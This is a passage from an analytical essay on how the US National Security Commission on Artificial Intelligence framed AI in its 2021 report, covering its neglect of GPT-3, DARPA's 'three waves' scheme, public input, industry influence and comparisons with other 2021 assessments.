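The agencies also spent "countless hours" explaining their missions and priorities, for which Bajraktari thanked them. Someone who hears every week about maintenance backlogs and unread satellite images will come to see AI as a way to clear them. That fits the commission's emphasis on data and integration, since these were the obstacles officials actually faced.

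DARPA, a Pentagon agency, probably shaped the forecast. It divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote down knowledge by hand. In the second, programs learned statistical patterns from data. In the third, still to come, systems would build models of cause and effect and adapt to their surroundings. DARPA launched a $2 billion programme in 2018 to bring about the third wave. The commission used the three-wave scheme in both the interim report and the final overview.

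DARPA's three waves described the research the agency wanted to fund. It had good reasons to fund work that companies were neglecting, but those reasons had no bearing on whether the companies' own method would stop improving. The scheme places GPT-3 in the second wave, which researchers were supposed to be leaving behind. A reader who accepts it will see a better text generator as a late success for an old method and expect future progress to come from hybrids and causal reasoning, which is roughly what the commission did.

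For its ten-year forecast, NSCAI cited a single event, an online debate on 23 December 2020 titled "Moving AI Forward: An Interdisciplinary Approach". Marcus, the best-known critic of scaling, hosted it, but the speakers included Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* supports scaling. The commission could therefore have found both sides of the argument in the debate it cited. It probably did not take the forecast from the debate, which took place less than four weeks before the public draft, because the interim report had already described the same direction of research.

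The estimate of "decades" had better support than the draft's footnotes provided. Michael Horowitz, listed in the interim report as an adviser to the commission, helped run a late-2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The commission did not cite the survey, but its view was typical among specialists.

#### What outsiders asked for

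On 26 February, three days before the commissioners approved the final report, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), a research group that advises governments, wrote to Schmidt and Work to complain of "too little input from the general public" and too few chances to comment formally. It also said the commission had opposed open meetings and access to its records until a lawsuit forced it to change. EPIC had brought that suit, and a judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them and release its records, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

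NSCAI was proud of its openness and wrote in the preface to its final report that it had made recommendations "only after consulting with a wide range" of groups. But consultation is not the same as public scrutiny. The commission published its consensus judgments in November 2019 and asked for written comments on them the following May, so outsiders were mostly commenting on views that the members had already agreed on.

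More public input would probably not have brought language models into the report. Neither EPIC nor the Center for AI and Digital Policy mentioned them, and both focused on the kinds of AI that governments were already buying. Both wanted the government to apply the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. They also wanted people to have a right to know how an automated decision about them was made. The center also asked for an independent oversight agency and urged the commission to reconsider its opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons.

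Outsiders offered the commission a principle on loss of control that it lacked. EPIC asked it to adopt the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, 12 principles that more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed. The last requires an institution to shut down an AI system if human control of it is "no longer possible". Adopting this principle would have obliged agencies to make sure they could switch their systems off, whether or not anyone believed that general AI was near.

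### A report written to become law

The commissioners were determined that their report would not go unread, as most advisory reports do. Schmidt and Work wrote of a "duty to convince" the country's leaders. One of the commission's working groups told the staff to collect "success stories" about federally funded basic research for use in reports and meetings. FedScoop found "one message above all" in the final report, that the government had to adopt AI quickly.

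The commission also drafted its own legislation. By September 2020, EPIC had counted 65 pages of it in the commission's first two quarterly reports, 45 of them in the March 2020 report, which was published before GPT-3 existed. In their September testimony, Schmidt and colleagues went through the pending defence bill section by section, noting where each chamber had taken up their proposals and where it had fallen short. Congress put a number of the proposals into law that winter.

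People who write for legislators tend to favour problems that somebody is already responsible for. The Pentagon can solve a shortage of programmers with scholarships and a new hiring rule, and a committee can vote the money. No agency or budget line covers the possibility that a text predictor might become a general-purpose tool. This largely explains why the commission called for research on value alignment without assigning it an agency or a sum of money. It also explains why the chapters are organised by government task rather than by kind of AI.

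A wish to alarm Congress does not explain why the commission neglected GPT-3. The program would have been an excellent exhibit in 2020, because a senator could have watched it write a speech. Schmidt and Work did mention a text generator in their letter of October 2020, but only in a list of marvels. Nor does that wish explain why the commission never proposed that companies report their largest training runs. Such a bill would have needed a threshold, a form and an agency to receive the reports, and the commission had drafted far more complicated bills. More likely, the members did not think the size of a training run mattered much.

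Schmidt and Work opened their letter with a dilemma from Kissinger. Leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and they have often lost it by the time they know enough. Schmidt and Work used the dilemma to argue for spending money on AI before its effects were clear. It applies at least as well to general AI, where a few modest precautions in 2021 would have kept choices open. The commission's draft encouraged researchers working on general AI but proposed no precautions.

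### The interests of the companies

Critics writing for The Nation, the AI Now Institute and Transformer have argued that presenting AI as a race served the industry because it brought public money and discouraged regulation. Defense One raised a similar question on the day the commissioners approved the report, noting that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had seats on the 15-member commission. Horvitz replied that the commission had involved civil society groups and academics. Chien added that the country needed universities, defence contractors and small businesses as well as the technology companies.

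The critics' best evidence is the commission's restraint on binding rules. EPIC reviewed the commission's proposals and found that they asked Congress to take only five modest steps to make AI ethical, such as setting up a board of experts and asking agencies to assess their own expertise. Yet the same reports asked Congress for tax credits and hundreds of millions of dollars. At a public meeting in July 2020, Horvitz defended the restraint, saying that people were "still learning a lot" about how to put ethical principles into practice. EPIC answered that the commission could not press for rapid adoption and leave the safeguards for later.

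The American Civil Liberties Union took the same view of the final report. Its lawyer Patrick Toomey told VentureBeat that the commission should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies came to depend on these systems. Caution about legislation also came from outside the cloud companies. At the July meeting Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator, warned that laws can be "static" while the technology moves on, and many people in Washington with no commercial stake in AI would have agreed with her.

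Other parts of the record are evidence against the charge of lobbying. Schmidt and colleagues told the House that AI research was dividing into "haves" in companies and "have nots" in universities, and they asked for a shared computing resource to narrow the gap. The commission also listed the consolidation of the AI industry among the threats to American competitiveness, which a pure lobbying exercise would have left out. But the shared resource would have run on commercial clouds, so the evidence is mixed.

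#### What the abstentions covered

The two chapters on which Moore and Horvitz abstained include the advice on buying cloud services and the shared computing resource. Horvitz told reporters he had stayed out of the recommendations on relations between government and business to avoid a conflict of interest "or the appearance of one". VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Catz of Oracle or Jassy of Amazon, although both companies also sold cloud services.

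Abstaining was proper, but it could affect only particular recommendations. The overview of the technology came before all of them and described what AI was, what it needed and where it was going. It follows Moore's account of the stack and quotes one of his articles. Ethics rules apply to members who stand to profit from a decision. They have no way of dealing with how a member's career shapes his view of the subject, and the members were there because of such experience.

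Business interests are a particularly poor explanation for the report's treatment of language models. Microsoft held a stake in OpenAI and a licence to GPT-3, and the other three companies sold the computing that large models need. If these companies had steered the report, the commission would probably have written more about scaling and urged the government to buy large amounts of computing power. Instead it ranked talent above everything else and described hardware as a means of processing data. Business interests could explain why the report did not discuss how far the government would come to depend on a few suppliers, but the commission may equally have overlooked this because it expected many small applications from many vendors.

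### Other assessments from 2021

Nearly everyone who wrote about AI that year shared some of the commission's gaps. In March 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040*, a forecast that it prepares every four years. The council expected AI to spread through healthcare, transport, education and farming. It described a range from narrow AI to a general intelligence that might one day match people, but wrote little about systems in between. No cloud companies helped write the forecast, and the council had no legislation to promote, yet it described AI in much the same way as the commission.

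A second comparison, with Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), contrasts with the first. Horvitz founded the project, and a panel of researchers publishes a report for it every few years. The commission's draft cited the 2016 edition on the subject of traffic planning. The next edition, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021. It treated language models as one of the most important recent advances and explained that they learn from patterns in ordinary text. It also discussed Sutton's essay and the dispute over whether building human knowledge into AI works in the long run, which the commission had not addressed.

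The AI100 panel had half a year longer than the commission, and its readers wanted to know about the science. But GPT-3 did not change between January and September, and Stanford's study of foundation models had reached similar conclusions a month before the panel. The panel was not far ahead of the commission on loss of control, though. It called dangers such as disinformation, unfair automated decisions and too much faith in technical fixes the most pressing.

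| Gap in the commission's work | Shared by others in 2021? | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Put general AI decades away | Yes, by most specialists | Prevailing expert opinion |
| Gave alignment no agency or budget | Largely | A report designed to produce legislation |
| Treated GPT-3 as a writing tool | By *Global Trends 2040*, but not by the Stanford groups | Judgments from 2019 and DARPA's three waves |
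| Expected applications built one by one from labelled data | Partly | Members' experience and agency briefings |
| Did not propose tracking large training runs | Yes, by most | The belief that applications mattered more than scale |
| Did not examine dependence on a few suppliers | Largely | Unclear; business interests are possible |

The mistake in the third row was the easiest for the commission to avoid. It had the GPT-3 paper, a member at the company that had licensed the model, an earlier briefing from OpenAI, and eight months to reconsider. The most likely reason for the mistake is that its members had agreed in 2019 on what AI was, had found that agreement useful, and saw GPT-3 as another example of AI as they understood it.

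The surviving papers are not enough to establish why the commission framed AI as it did. Most of the released summary of the September 2019 working groups is blacked out under a rule that lets agencies withhold their internal deliberations. Records from the second half of 2020 would be more useful, because they might show whether any commissioner argued that GPT-3 should change the commission's view of AI, and how the others replied.
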